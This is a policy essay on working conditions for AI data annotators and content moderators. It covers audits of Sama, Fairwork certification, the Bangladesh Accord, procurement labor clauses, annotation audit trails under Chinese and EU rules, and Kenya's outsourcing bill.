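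According to IFC's *Environmental & Social Review Summary* (2022), IFC staff visited Sama's offices in Kampala, Gulu and Nairobi over three days in September, met the chief executive and other managers, and read policies and audit reports. They also interviewed safety committee representatives from both countries and a sample of employees in Uganda. The summary lists no interviews with ordinary employees in Nairobi, where Sama's Facebook moderators worked, although one of them had sued Sama and Meta four months before the visit. IFC published the summary less than a month before Sama announced it was laying off its moderators.

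Concentrating on Uganda made sense for an investment there. But Sama was one company with a few large clients, so a crisis in Nairobi could threaten jobs in Gulu. Vota complains that the development institutions never accounted for the risk of losing one big client. Early Warning System's *Samasource (IFC-47109)* (2023) directs workers with complaints to IFC's ombudsman, who can investigate whether IFC followed its own rules on a project it finances.

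Of these assessments, Fairwork's came closest to identifying the danger. It found that Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, paid no severance when a fixed-term contract expired, and "benched" workers without pay while they waited for another one. Fixing these problems would have reduced the harm to workers when Meta left in 2026, but it wouldn't have kept Meta's business. The assessments all examined Sama, not Meta, which made the decision to leave.

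Thai labor researcher Kriangsak Teerakowitkajorn argues in *AI Labor in Asia* (2025) that "ethical" audits and voluntary codes help companies delay real change and never shift power to workers. The Sama interviews partly support this, since workers said they were afraid to organize despite a new policy on their right to do so. But Fairwork got Sama to count meetings and corrections as paid time, which matters to someone earning $238 a month.

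### Certifying the developer

Fairwork now certifies the company that commissions the work, which could be a frontier developer. Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI* explains that the company has to identify its suppliers, make them cooperate and allow confidential contact with workers. Certification can't go ahead if a supplier refuses access, so Sama's refusal to open its offices in 2025 might have prevented its client from being certified.

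Fairwork certificates have two levels. An "Onboard" certificate lasts 12 months and means that Fairwork has investigated a project and the company has accepted a binding plan to fix the problems. "Endorsed" means that the company has fixed them. A government that asked only for "a Fairwork certificate" could end up with a supplier that still falls short on every principle. Earlier descriptions were even looser. In Fairwork's *Certification Pathways*, a company could earn the first badge during the initial phase of mapping suppliers and risks.

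The certificate covers a defined project, and its scope usually includes annotation and moderation but not model development. A developer could certify its routine labeling and leave out its most sensitive projects. The public might not learn much about the certified project, because Fairwork's *Certification FAQs* says that audit reports stay confidential unless the company chooses to publish them.

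Another problem is that the stages before a Fairwork decision take a total of 23 to 40 weeks, while a developer may buy a set of ratings over six weeks. Many individual projects would be finished before the interviews began, so Fairwork would have to certify a continuing program of work.

### Factories that passed inspection

On August 20, 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions. Social Accountability International, the organization behind the standard, gives this date in its *Q & A* (2012). Twenty-two days later the factory burned and about 260 people died. Bars on windows and exits had trapped workers inside, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labor groups.

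RINA had left the audit to a subcontractor in Karachi, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* by ECCHR, a Berlin legal organization that worked with the victims' families. The auditor missed that the factory lacked a working fire alarm and adequate emergency exits. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits.

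In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* describes how the German company TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparel, one of the factories inside, a few months earlier. The audit report praised the building's "good construction quality" and missed child labor, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*. TÜV Rheinland defended itself by saying that a social audit isn't an engineering survey. That distinction is reasonable, but it is a concern for using labor audits to make AI models safer, because an auditor can find every payslip in order without noticing that raters have too little time to read what they rate.

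ECCHR blames several features of commercial auditing. Factories often know when the auditor is coming, and auditors may not talk to workers away from the workplace. A factory that only wants the certificate can look for a lenient auditor, and its customers demand both a certificate and a lower price. ECCHR was campaigning against these companies, but independent research supports much of its account. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before and when they had less training.

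The best test of who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared ordinary audits, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor, with the researchers' own measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, but the true figure was 59 percent. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

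Unpaid overtime is harder to recheck than factory emissions, though an auditor could compare the logs from labeling software with payslips. A Fairwork certificate is probably more reliable than an ordinary social audit, because Fairwork is a nonprofit and interviews workers in confidence. But the company seeking the certificate still pays for it. Paying for certification from a common fund would remove that weakness.

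### What the Bangladesh Accord did differently

Within a month of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the agreement, which covered about 1,600 factories and 2 million workers.

Brands paid into a common fund according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. The fund hired engineers, who inspected every factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers and published the results. Brands had to set prices and terms that let factories afford the repairs, and they agreed to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand had to stop buying from it. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought was unsafe. The unions could take a brand to binding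 arbitration and enforce the award in the brand's home courts.

In the first round, inspectors found more than 80,000 hazards in 1,106 factories, or about 72 each. When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85 percent of the problems from the initial inspections, though many had missed their deadlines. The unions took two brands to arbitration and settled both cases. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

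It is hard to say how many lives the Accord saved, since the government and a rival group of American brands were also inspecting factories. Its inspections also left out some hazards. The Accord began a pilot to check boilers only after one exploded at a factory called Multifabs in 2017, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. But TÜV Rheinland's audit of the same factory had not mentioned the problems that the Accord had already published.

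| What made the Accord work | Could data work have it? |
|---|---|
| Unions could enforce the contract against buyers | Yes, if developers signed |
| Buyers paid inspectors from a common fund | Yes, and cheaply |
| Inspectors published results for each site | Partly, because developers would keep instructions and model answers secret |
| Buyers helped pay for repairs and kept ordering | Possible, but many data-work contracts last only weeks |
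| All buyers dropped a factory that refused | Yes for vendors' offices, less easily for platforms |
| Hazards were physical and stayed in one place | Rarely, though exposure and time per task leave records |

In some ways an agreement like the Accord should be easier in data work than in clothing. The Accord had to bring together more than 200 brands, while about five developers account for most spending on training data. A $500,000 fee would be about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in 15 minutes. UNI, which signed the Accord, already represents service workers and has an agreement with Teleperformance. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing companies that do data work. Of those that indicated where the work happens, 87 percent do at least some of it on site, so inspectors would have offices to visit.

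The Accord's right to refuse unsafe work would be especially useful. For raters, it could include a right to skip questions they can't judge, which would probably improve the model too.

But developers have much less reason to sign. The clothing brands signed after a catastrophe that left their labels in the rubble. Harm to data workers is dispersed and private, and many of them don't know which developer they work for. Brands also needed Bangladesh, because few other countries had enough factories to replace it, and one that did, China, had higher costs. A developer can replace most data workers much faster. An accord for data work would therefore have to bind developers wherever they bought the work.

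### Purchasing conditions that worked

A purchasing condition makes a sale, a loan or access to a market depend on how the supplier treats workers. In a 1999 trade agreement, the United States limited imports of Cambodian clothing but offered to raise the limit by up to 14 percent a year if the industry substantially complied with labor law. The United States first refused the increase, then granted a smaller one after Cambodia agreed to let the ILO, the UN's labor agency, inspect factories. Later increases were larger.

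Every Cambodian exporter had an interest in the result because the reward went to the whole industry. Clothing jobs grew quickly in those years, so better conditions didn't have to drive buyers away. The reward ended with the quotas after 2004, but the ILO's inspections continued. In 2006 the program stopped naming factories that broke the rules. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that improvement slowed but factories didn't return to their old practices.

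No country limits imports of ratings, so a buyer state cannot offer Kenya a larger import quota in return for better labor standards. It could offer work instead. For example, Norway could pay for safety testing in Swahili and reserve the contract for vendors that met its labor terms. That would support good employers but would hardly affect a frontier developer's own purchases.

Electronics Watch, an organization based in Amsterdam, is a closer model for an AI buyer. Universities, cities and other public bodies pay it to monitor the factories that make their computers. They put its terms into their contracts, including a duty to disclose where the equipment is made, and local groups interview workers away from the factory. After an investigation at Cal-Comp, an electronics manufacturer in Thailand, the company agreed in 2019 to repay recruitment fees to more than 10,000 migrant workers.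 A single university buying a few hundred printers could not have investigated the factory itself. Cal-Comp's big corporate customers were also under pressure, so the public buyers were not solely responsible for the repayment.

Labor clauses in government contracts can easily miss data work. A standard clause in US government contracts bans forced labor, the confiscation of workers' passports and recruitment fees charged to workers. It applies to services and subcontractors, and an agency can end the contract over a breach. But it mainly protects people working on that contract, so it probably wouldn't cover a rater who helped train a model a year before the government bought access to it.

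### A clause for AI contracts

The European Union's voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI treat labeling as one of the steps a supplier must manage to get suitable data, but they don't set pay, hours or exposure limits for the people who do the labeling. GIZ recommends pilot projects in which public buyers require suppliers to pay living wages and disclose their subcontractors.

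A public body could write such a clause as follows. Some of its terms come from Fairwork's certification principles, and its method of paying the auditor comes from the Accord.

1. These terms apply to all data work that the supplier or its subcontractors buy, after signature, for any model version provided under this contract.
2. Workers earn at least a local living wage for all working time, including training, waiting and corrections.
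3. Workers receive a realistic time estimate for each task and pay for any reasonable extra time. They may decline tasks that they find distressing or lack the knowledge to judge, without losing pay or future work.
4. The supplier limits daily exposure to disturbing material and provides independent counseling.
5. No confidentiality agreement stops a worker from reporting a danger to workers or the public to the auditor or a regulator.
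6. The supplier gives the auditor a list of vendors, countries and numbers of workers. The buyers choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. It interviews workers without their managers present and publishes its findings on labor, but keeps instructions and model answers secret.
7. The supplier fixes breaches within 90 days and doesn't drop a vendor because its workers complained. Until it has fixed them, the buyer may withhold 5 percent of its fees.

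The first term deals with the problem in the American clause. Developers release new models so often that much of the data work on the versions an agency uses during a three-year contract would happen after signing. Limiting the terms to those models also makes the clause easier to defend under European procurement law, which Norway follows. That law requires contract conditions to relate to what the government is buying, so an agency couldn't set conditions on all of a developer's work.

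The fifth term matters most for AI safety. Fairwork's principle protects workers who report health and safety concerns, which most readers would take to mean concerns about the workers' own health and safety. Extending it to dangers to the public would protect a red-teamer who thought the developer was ignoring a serious flaw. This term and outside access to vendors are among the terms a developer would resist most.

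Suppose a Norwegian agency buys access for 20,000 employees at $30 a month each. The contract is worth $7.2 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three and a half hours. Withholding 5 percent of that would cost the developer $360,000 a year, while doubling the pay of 1,108 workers in Nairobi would cost about $4 million a year. The developer would rather lose the customer, or would offer its standard terms and wait for the agency to give in. An agency that bought the model through a cloud company would have even less influence, because its contract might be with Microsoft or Amazon rather than the developer.

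Such a buyer could probably get copies of existing policies, a list of countries where the data work is done, and perhaps a promise to certify one project. It might also get a few cheap improvements. In Verdict's *Workers powering the AI industry face terrible conditions*, Fairwork's founder, Mark Graham, says dozens of useful changes, such as clearer contracts and better communication with managers, cost nothing. The buyer almost certainly couldn't get its auditor into a secret red-teaming project.

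Competition between developers could get an agency slightly better labor terms. The agency could give labor terms 10 of the 100 points when it compares bids, rather than require them and risk rejecting every frontier model. If one developer scored 83 on price and quality but offered nothing on labor, and another scored 79 but earned 8 points by accepting most of the labor terms, the second would win by 87 to 83. The agency would not have to accept a much worse model, but a developer more than 10 points ahead on price and quality could ignore the labor terms and still win.

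If twenty agencies of the same size bought jointly, they would together spend $144 million a year, and the raise in Nairobi would cost less than 3 percent of that. A company that spends billions would notice losing them all but could survive it. The agencies could also share an auditor, as the members of Electronics Watch do. Any agency that wanted to avoid the clause could download an open model, but it would then have no contract with the developer and no way to ask about the developer's workers.

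## Audit trails and state rules on how annotation is done

Auditors can learn about raters' pay and managers through confidential interviews, but they need records made at the time to establish how long a rater spent on a particular answer or whether the resulting label helped train a model. Vendors' software probably creates most of these records already, and China expects its AI industry to keep some of them, mainly to control what models produce. Outsiders in host states can see very few of these records, and even a complete vendor log does not cover what happens after the developer mixes the data into training.

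### What one record would contain

An audit trail for data work would log every item a worker handles. Suppose Achieng, the imaginary rater in Nairobi who judges violent material at 40 seconds an item, has to decide whether a 200-word model answer would help a user who wanted to write an anonymous threat.

| Field | Achieng's record | Who probably holds it now | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
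| Task | Item 88213, "Does this answer help with a threat?" She chose "no" | Vendor and developer | Labor inspector and safety evaluator |
| Instruction version | Version 7 of the violence guidelines; her last training covered version 6 | Vendor and developer | Safety evaluator |
| Worker identifier | W-0417, Nairobi, fluent in English and Swahili | Vendor | Labor inspector and safety evaluator |
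| Time | Opened at 14:02:10, submitted at 14:02:48 | Vendor | Labor inspector and safety evaluator |
| Pay | 1.7 cents, canceled after rejection | Vendor | Labor inspector |
| Exposure | Violent text, 498th item since 8:00, one 30-minute break | Vendor, if anyone counts | Labor inspector and safety evaluator |
| Quality check | Reviewer W-0093 chose "yes", and an arbitrator agreed with the reviewer | Vendor | Safety evaluator |
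| Rejection | Rejected, like 30 of her other labels that day | Vendor | Labor inspector and safety evaluator |
| Training set | Corrected label went into version 3 of a filter's training data | Developer | Safety evaluator |

A labor inspector could see that Achieng had worked on violent text for five and a half hours with one break, and had lost about 6 percent of her pay to rejections. A safety evaluator would notice that she spent 38 seconds on a text that takes most people about 48 seconds to read, and that she had not been trained on the guidelines she was using. The evaluator would want to know how many other labels in the same dataset were produced this way.

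The inspector would ask whether Achieng should have been paid for the rejected work, and the evaluator would ask whether 31 rejections in one day point to a tired rater, a harsh reviewer or a badly written guideline. With thousands of such records, researchers could also test whether exhausted raters make the same mistakes as one another.

Storage is no obstacle. An entry like this takes up about a kilobyte, so a million of them would fit on a phone.

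### China's rules

China probably has the most detailed state rules on how annotation is done. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires these companies to write clear labeling rules, spot-check the labels and train labelers. Article 19 requires them to explain their training data and labeling rules to government inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) notes that the final text dropped a fine for companies that ignored correction orders, but regulators can still suspend a service, which would usually cost a developer much more.

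The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, contains the details. It is a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. It divides annotators into four roles: labelers, reviewers who check the labels, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who spot-check everyone else. Nobody should both label and review on the same task.

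Under the standard, annotators must pass a test before they start work, then train and take a test again after any major change to the labeling rules. The platform must log who did what and when. If someone corrects a label, the vendor records both versions, who made each one and when. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, and if more than 5 percent of the safety labels in a batch fail review, the vendor must discard the batch. A batch with Achieng's rejection rate would exceed that limit.

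To check compliance with the standard, an assessor carries out an ordinary action on the labeling platform and looks for an accurate entry in the log. Under a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), assessors read at least ten sets of task records and logs to confirm that different people did the labeling and the review. The companion standard supports the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion, so a company launching a chatbot has a practical reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated the companion standard, doubts that its stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

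"Safety" has a broad meaning here. The companion standard's first group of risks includes inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image, as well as promoting terrorism and violence. The annotation standard also recommends a minimum share of safety labels. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), an earlier draft, set the minimum at 30 percent of the annotations used for fine-tuning, but the final version recommends 3 percent of a dataset. A rule like this influences what a model learns to refuse much more directly than a rule on wages could. A government could use it to suppress criticism as well as to prevent harm.

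If Achieng's vendor followed the Chinese standard, most of her record would exist, but the pay and exposure fields would be empty. The standard has no rules on pay, hours or breaks. The last field in her record might be partly filled under a third Chinese standard. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* describes that standard, under which training data carries metadata such as its source, the dataset's name and the names of organizations.

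The China Electronic Chamber of Commerce's draft *Compliance guidelines on data labeling for artificial intelligence* (2025) includes a model contract that requires the vendor to keep operation logs for two years and lets the client read them at any time. A vendor that subcontracts without written consent owes 20 percent of the contract's value. Both terms would help a labor inspector find out who is working for whom, but they give rights only to the client. The draft mentions psychological evaluation as part of screening people for highly confidential work, along with political and criminal record checks.

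### What a host state could copy

Kenya could apply several of these rules to a vendor's office without the developer's help. It could require separate labelers and reviewers, new training whenever instructions change substantially, and correction records that preserve the original label. Its inspectors could test the logs by performing trial actions, as Chinese assessors do. Kenya would have to add its own rules on pay and exposure to harmful content.

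These rules would probably improve the labels more than a higher minimum wage would, and they would be cheap. If reviewing a label takes as long as making it, a second person paid Achieng's rate could review a million labels for about $17,000 in wages. A vendor's margin might triple that, but developers already pay for much of this checking because they want usable data.

Copying Article 19 would be harder. China can demand a developer's labeling rules because the developer wants to keep serving the Chinese public, and Article 20 lets it block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Kenya could also threaten to block a chatbot, but much of the harm would fall on its own users. India, with a far larger market, could make the threat more credibly.

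An independent body with no power to change annotation guidelines would be a better reader of them than a host state's ministry, because guidelines on political speech would interest a ruling party as much as a safety evaluator. Developers would also have less reason to refuse such a body access.

### What the EU's AI Act would reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training data, but this documentation would reveal almost nothing about Achieng's work. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the text in force since July 2026, sets out separate duties to regulators, companies that build on the model, and the public.

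| Who gets the information | What the developer provides | What they might learn about Achieng's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content | That the developer obtained some labeled text from third parties |
| Companies that build on the model | The type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it | That people labeled part of it |
| EU and national regulators, on request | Fuller technical documentation, including how the developer obtained and selected the data | Perhaps the vendor's name and its checking methods |

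The public summary covers human feedback, because the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. But a developer has to name a private dataset from a third party only if the dataset is publicly known, and can describe the others in general terms. The developer reports the amount of text, images or other data by choosing from three very broad ranges, and doesn't have to disclose the exact mix. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for getting the summary wrong.

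The EU AI Act's annexes set the minimum contents for the other two audiences. *Annex XII* (2024) covers companies that build on the model, and *Annex XI* covers regulators. Neither list includes pay, working time or exposure. Developers of open models are exempt from both unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

Article 53 lets the Commission amend both annexes as technology develops. It could use this power to add the number of raters, their languages and the typical time per item, all of which affect data quality. Adding pay would be much harder to justify as a response to new technology. The extra information would also stay with European officials, who must protect trade secrets, so a Kenyan inspector would have no right to it.

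### Asking for one's own records

Workers can already demand some of their records under data protection law, which lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. Software that times and scores raters all day produces a lot of this data.

Between September 2024 and March 2025, the nonprofit PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union helped workers in Kenya and Nigeria send access requests to employers such as Sama and Teleperformance. *DATA4MODS*, the project's own account, reports that the companies often ignored the requests or answered late or incompletely. The project still built a database of working conditions from what it received. According to GIZ, the requested data included productivity, accuracy and screen time, and gave the union evidence for legal challenges. *DATA4MODS* mentions no ruling or formal complaint, but says the union can now prepare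 complaints to regulators.

GIZ wrongly states that the right to make these requests exists only under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people access to their data, as do Nigeria's 2023 act and the laws of Ghana and the Philippines. The GDPR can also help African workers whose employer is European, as Teleperformance is, because it covers data that a company handles in the course of its European operations, even if the person lives elsewhere. Host states therefore mostly provide the right already, but enforcement is weak.

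European courts have enforced the right against companies that manage people with software. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them. A Kenyan regulator could follow that reasoning but wouldn't have to.

If Achieng made a request for her data, she should get her times, scores, pay and rejections. She might also get her labels and the reviewer's comments. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's remarks are the candidate's personal data, and a reviewed label is fairly similar. She would probably not get the instructions, which the vendor would call a trade secret, or learn which dataset her labels went into. Her request would also cover only her own history, but fifty colleagues who pooled theirs could work out how fast the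 whole team has to work.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to keep their guidelines secret, since the guidelines would help someone trying to get around a model's refusals. But a broad confidentiality agreement can also stop Achieng from telling a union how many violent passages she reads, or from telling a regulator that the guidelines are dangerous.

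A law can allow such reports and still protect the secrets. Ghana's Whistleblower Act of 2006 protects employees who tell certain authorities about dangers to a community's health or safety, and voids contract terms that try to prevent such reports. The EU's trade secrets directive lets workers disclose a secret to their representatives when necessary, and protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Lawmakers didn't write either law with raters in mind. A moderator in Accra who relied on the Ghanaian act would be taking a risk, especially if the authority receiving the report didn't understand what a reward model was. The act may not cover self-employed platform workers.

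The simplest way to protect trade secrets is to show each official only the part of the record they need. A labor inspector needs the time, pay and exposure fields but not the text of the guidelines. The vendor could instead supply a fingerprint of the text, a short code that a standard program computes from it. Changing one word changes the code, so the inspector could confirm that everyone worked from the same version without reading it. A safety evaluator would still have to read the guidelines, but on site and without taking copies.

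Fingerprints are an established technology, and both China's measures and the AI Act already require officials to keep information confidential. Developers would still have to trust the host government with whatever its evaluators read.

### Workers' privacy

An audit trail also puts annotators under surveillance. Achieng's records would show how fast she works, how often she errs and how much disturbing material she has read. If she rates political or religious answers, they would also give some indication of her opinions. Managers could use the records to set a higher quota.

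Evaluators don't need her name, so the vendor can give them a code instead and keep the key that links codes to people. This works for a team of 200 but not for three Swahili speakers on a small project, who would be easy to identify. For small teams, an evaluator might see only totals. The trail should also contain only the nine fields above, with no screenshots or keystroke records, and the state could forbid employers from using the exposure field in decisions about pay or dismissal.

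Under the Chinese industry draft, by contrast, the platform monitors how often and at what hours each account labels and reports anything unusual. This could help catch someone poisoning the data, so protecting workers' privacy conflicts with protecting the model. A compromise would be to monitor accounts for sabotage but require a person to review the evidence before anyone loses work.

### Forged logs and work from home

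A vendor that would lose a contract over bad records has a reason to falsify them. One defense is to chain the entries together. The vendor computes a fingerprint of the first entry, then computes each later fingerprint from the new entry combined with the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. If the vendor sends the latest fingerprint to the labor ministry each evening, it can't quietly rewrite that day's log later. Web browsers already use a similar method, Certificate Transparency, to detect fraudulent website certificates. Adapting it to data work would require little that is new, but chained logs are not known to be used in labor inspections of data work.

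Chaining prevents later changes to the log but doesn't catch entries that were false from the start. If workers got a daily receipt listing their hours, items and pay, an inspector could compare a sample of receipts with the log. If 5 percent of entries were false, checking 60 at random would turn up at least one mismatch about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). This depends on workers being willing to show their receipts. It also misses work done outside the system, such as the unpaid meetings that Sama's workers described to Fairwork, so inspectors would still have to talk to workers.

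GIZ argues that traditional compliance checks depend on visible worksites, which remote data work doesn't have. For remote annotators, the Chinese standard requires only secure devices and connections. The industry draft suggests a virtual desktop with software that audits workers' behavior. This protects the client's data but subjects workers to monitoring in their homes.

A labor inspector has less need to visit the rater's workplace, because the log is on the platform's server wherever the rater is. The inspector needs power over the platform, which may have no office in the country. A host state could require the platform to appoint a local representative, as the GDPR requires of many foreign companies that serve or track people in the EU. The state could also compare the platform's pay records with those of payment companies. This would show what an account received, but not necessarily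 who did the work. Workers sometimes rent accounts from people in places a platform still serves, and these workers would have the worst terms and no records in their own names.

### Where the trail breaks

Only the developer can fill in the last field of Achieng's record. After the vendor delivers its labels, the developer sorts them, mixes in other data and trains on the result. Her label then affects the model only through a tiny change spread across many parameters.

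A developer can fairly easily record whether a label entered training by listing the items in each dataset and noting in its training log which datasets it used. An outsider would still have to trust the list. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check such claims. The developer gives a verifier its training data, its code and copies of the model saved at different points in training. The verifier then tests whether each copy has memorized the data that the developer says it was trained on just before it was saved. They tested the method only on language models that were tiny by today's standards, and it requires the developer to reveal almost everything it wants to keep secret.

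Finding out whether the label mattered takes an experiment. In 2023, Anthropic researchers estimated which training texts had most influenced particular answers from models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the estimates are approximate and concerned pre-training text. A more direct method is to train a model with and without those labels and compare the results. Repeating a frontier model's whole training would be far too expensive, but a filter is a much smaller model. An evaluator with the nine fields could ask the developer to retrain the filter, replacing all labels made after the fifth hour of a shift with the same number from rested raters, and see whether the new filter catches more threats. Only the developer could run that experiment, though Kenya could supply the records for it.

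## Whether host governments would use the lever, alone or together

Host governments mostly want more data work, and a rule that might send it elsewhere is unlikely to win much domestic support. Kenya's parliament is close to passing a bill that would make outsourcing companies responsible for their workers' claims. Critics expect the bill to protect foreign clients such as Meta from those claims. A country that raises standards alone risks losing jobs to its neighbors, so the sixth premise depends largely on whether several countries could act together. They could start with the International Labour Organization's new Convention No. 193, but it covers only part of data work.

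### What a data job is worth in Nairobi

The best evidence of what a host state could lose is a randomized trial. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 young people who had applied for a free ten-day digital skills course run by Sama. Their average age was 24, and 60 percent were unemployed. The trial randomly assigned 281 applicants to get nothing, 286 to get the course, and 548 to get the course and a referral to a job at Sama.

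About two and a half years later, the people with a referral were earning 37 percent more than the comparison group, who got nothing. Only about half of those referred had ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably much larger. People who took only the course were earning less than the comparison group after 16 months, and their lead by the end could easily be chance. A government that lost the jobs therefore could not make up for them with training.

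Women with a referral gained 60 percent and men 26 percent. The referral group also worked 22 percent more hours, which implies that they earned only about 12 percent more per hour (1.37 / 1.22) and that most of the benefit came from having more work. When Kenya imposed its first pandemic restrictions, the comparison group's income fell sharply and the referral group's didn't, because Sama let people work from home. The researchers had only about a month of data from that period.

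Sama was a partner in the study by Atkin and colleagues, and the jobs were mostly tagging images and sorting data. The referral group reported greater life satisfaction, but we can infer little from that about people who read descriptions of abuse all day. A labor minister would still find the earnings result hard to dispute.

### Kenya's bill on outsourcing

In November 2024 Aaron Cheruiyot, the majority leader in Kenya's Senate, introduced the *Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*. It deals mainly with investment, housing, land and counterfeit goods, but three clauses concern outsourced workers. Mzalendo, a group that monitors Kenya's parliament, has published the text.

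Clause 10 would count people who earn a wage or salary in outsourcing as employees, whether they work in an office or remotely. Clause 11 would make the outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" under the contract, and would bar it from arguing in its defense that someone else benefited from the work. Clause 12 would extend workplace safety law to remote locations, including workers' homes.

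People disagree about what clause 11 does. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a way to make companies like Sama accountable to their staff. *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* (Wanjiku, 2025) reports that the workers who challenged the bill read it as placing all liability on the vendor, even when the technology company provides the tools, manages the work and benefits from it.

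Both readings have some support. As published, the clause doesn't mention the client, so it would stop Sama from blaming Meta without expressly stopping a moderator from suing Meta. But the bill also defines an employer as whoever entered into the contract to employ the worker. A judge applying both provisions would find it harder to treat Meta as the moderators' real employer, as a Kenyan judge provisionally did in 2023. The Court of Appeal set aside that judge's orders in 2024, but it ruled that the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya and left the question of who employed them for trial. Claims that don't depend on an employment contract, such as those based on constitutional rights, might survive. With Sama in liquidation, a right to sue only the vendor could be worth very little.

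The government argues that the bill would create jobs. The majority leader in the National Assembly, Kimani Ichung'wah, told members that the current Employment Act assumes a letter of appointment and a physical workplace, and that recognizing remote workers would open up more work (Capital News). Cheruiyot said the trade ministry had collected the proposals from industry to make Kenya more attractive to investors, according to Kenyans.co.ke. Workers would gain some protection too, since safety law would cover someone labeling data at home for a Kenyan outsourcing company, and the company couldn't avoid a claim by arguing that responsibility lay abroad.

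Labor leaders object that the bill was written for investors. Wycliffe Alutalala of the Africa Tech Workers Movement asks the government to classify people hired online as employees instead of contractors (Kipruto 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Clause 10 of the bill covers only people on a wage or salary, so a freelancer who labels images for a platform would gain nothing from it.

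### Is it law?

The bill does not appear to have become law. Kenya's National Assembly (2026) lists it as passed on August 19, 2026, and due to go back to the Senate, with no presidential assent.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Kenya publishes the bill |
| December 2024 | President William Ruto promises that nobody will take outsourcing companies to court again |
| August 2025 | The Senate passes the bill |
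| September 2025 | Technology workers ask the High Court to stop it |
| June 2026 | The High Court dismisses their petition |
| August 2026 | The National Assembly passes the bill and sends it back to the Senate |

Ruto has signed other bills since then, but this one was not among the four that Capital News reported in September, and the six he signed on November 26 all began in the National Assembly (Capital News). Reports that say the bill became law may have confused it with a separate Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which the government had in the National Assembly in 2024. Ruto signed that bill on December 11, the same month as his promise.

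The bill's return to the Senate suggests that the National Assembly changed it, so the wording of clause 11 may have changed since 2024. If the Senate rejects the changes, a committee from both houses will have to negotiate a common text.

Ruto made his promise while the moderators' cases against Meta were still in court (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). The workers who went to court in 2025 accused the Senate of "legislative capture" (Mutura, 2025, *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*) and argued that it had ignored the public's submissions. Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled that the bill wasn't yet law, that the National Assembly could still amend it, and that the workers could come back if someone violated their rights (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). He didn't decide whether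 the workers were right. They will probably return to court if Ruto signs the bill.

### The Philippines, India and Ghana

Kenya also competes for this work with its neighbors and other countries. The "EPZ" in the name of Sama's Kenyan company stands for export processing zone, a scheme that gives exporters a ten-year holiday from corporate tax. Ghana offers a similar holiday to companies in its free zones. In 2024 the Philippines changed its tax law so that outsourcing companies could let up to half their staff work from home without losing their tax breaks. The change suits companies and many workers, but it leaves inspectors with fewer offices to visit.

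The Philippine House of Representatives also passed a bill in 2023 that would have required written contracts and timely payment for freelancers, but it did not become law in that Congress.

India has gone further on platforms. Its Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, makes platforms pay 1 to 2 percent of their turnover into a welfare fund for gig workers. A fee of that size would hardly change where a vendor hires. India is the host state best placed to act alone because it has a large home market and a very large supply of graduates. None of the four countries appears to have a law specifically for data annotation.

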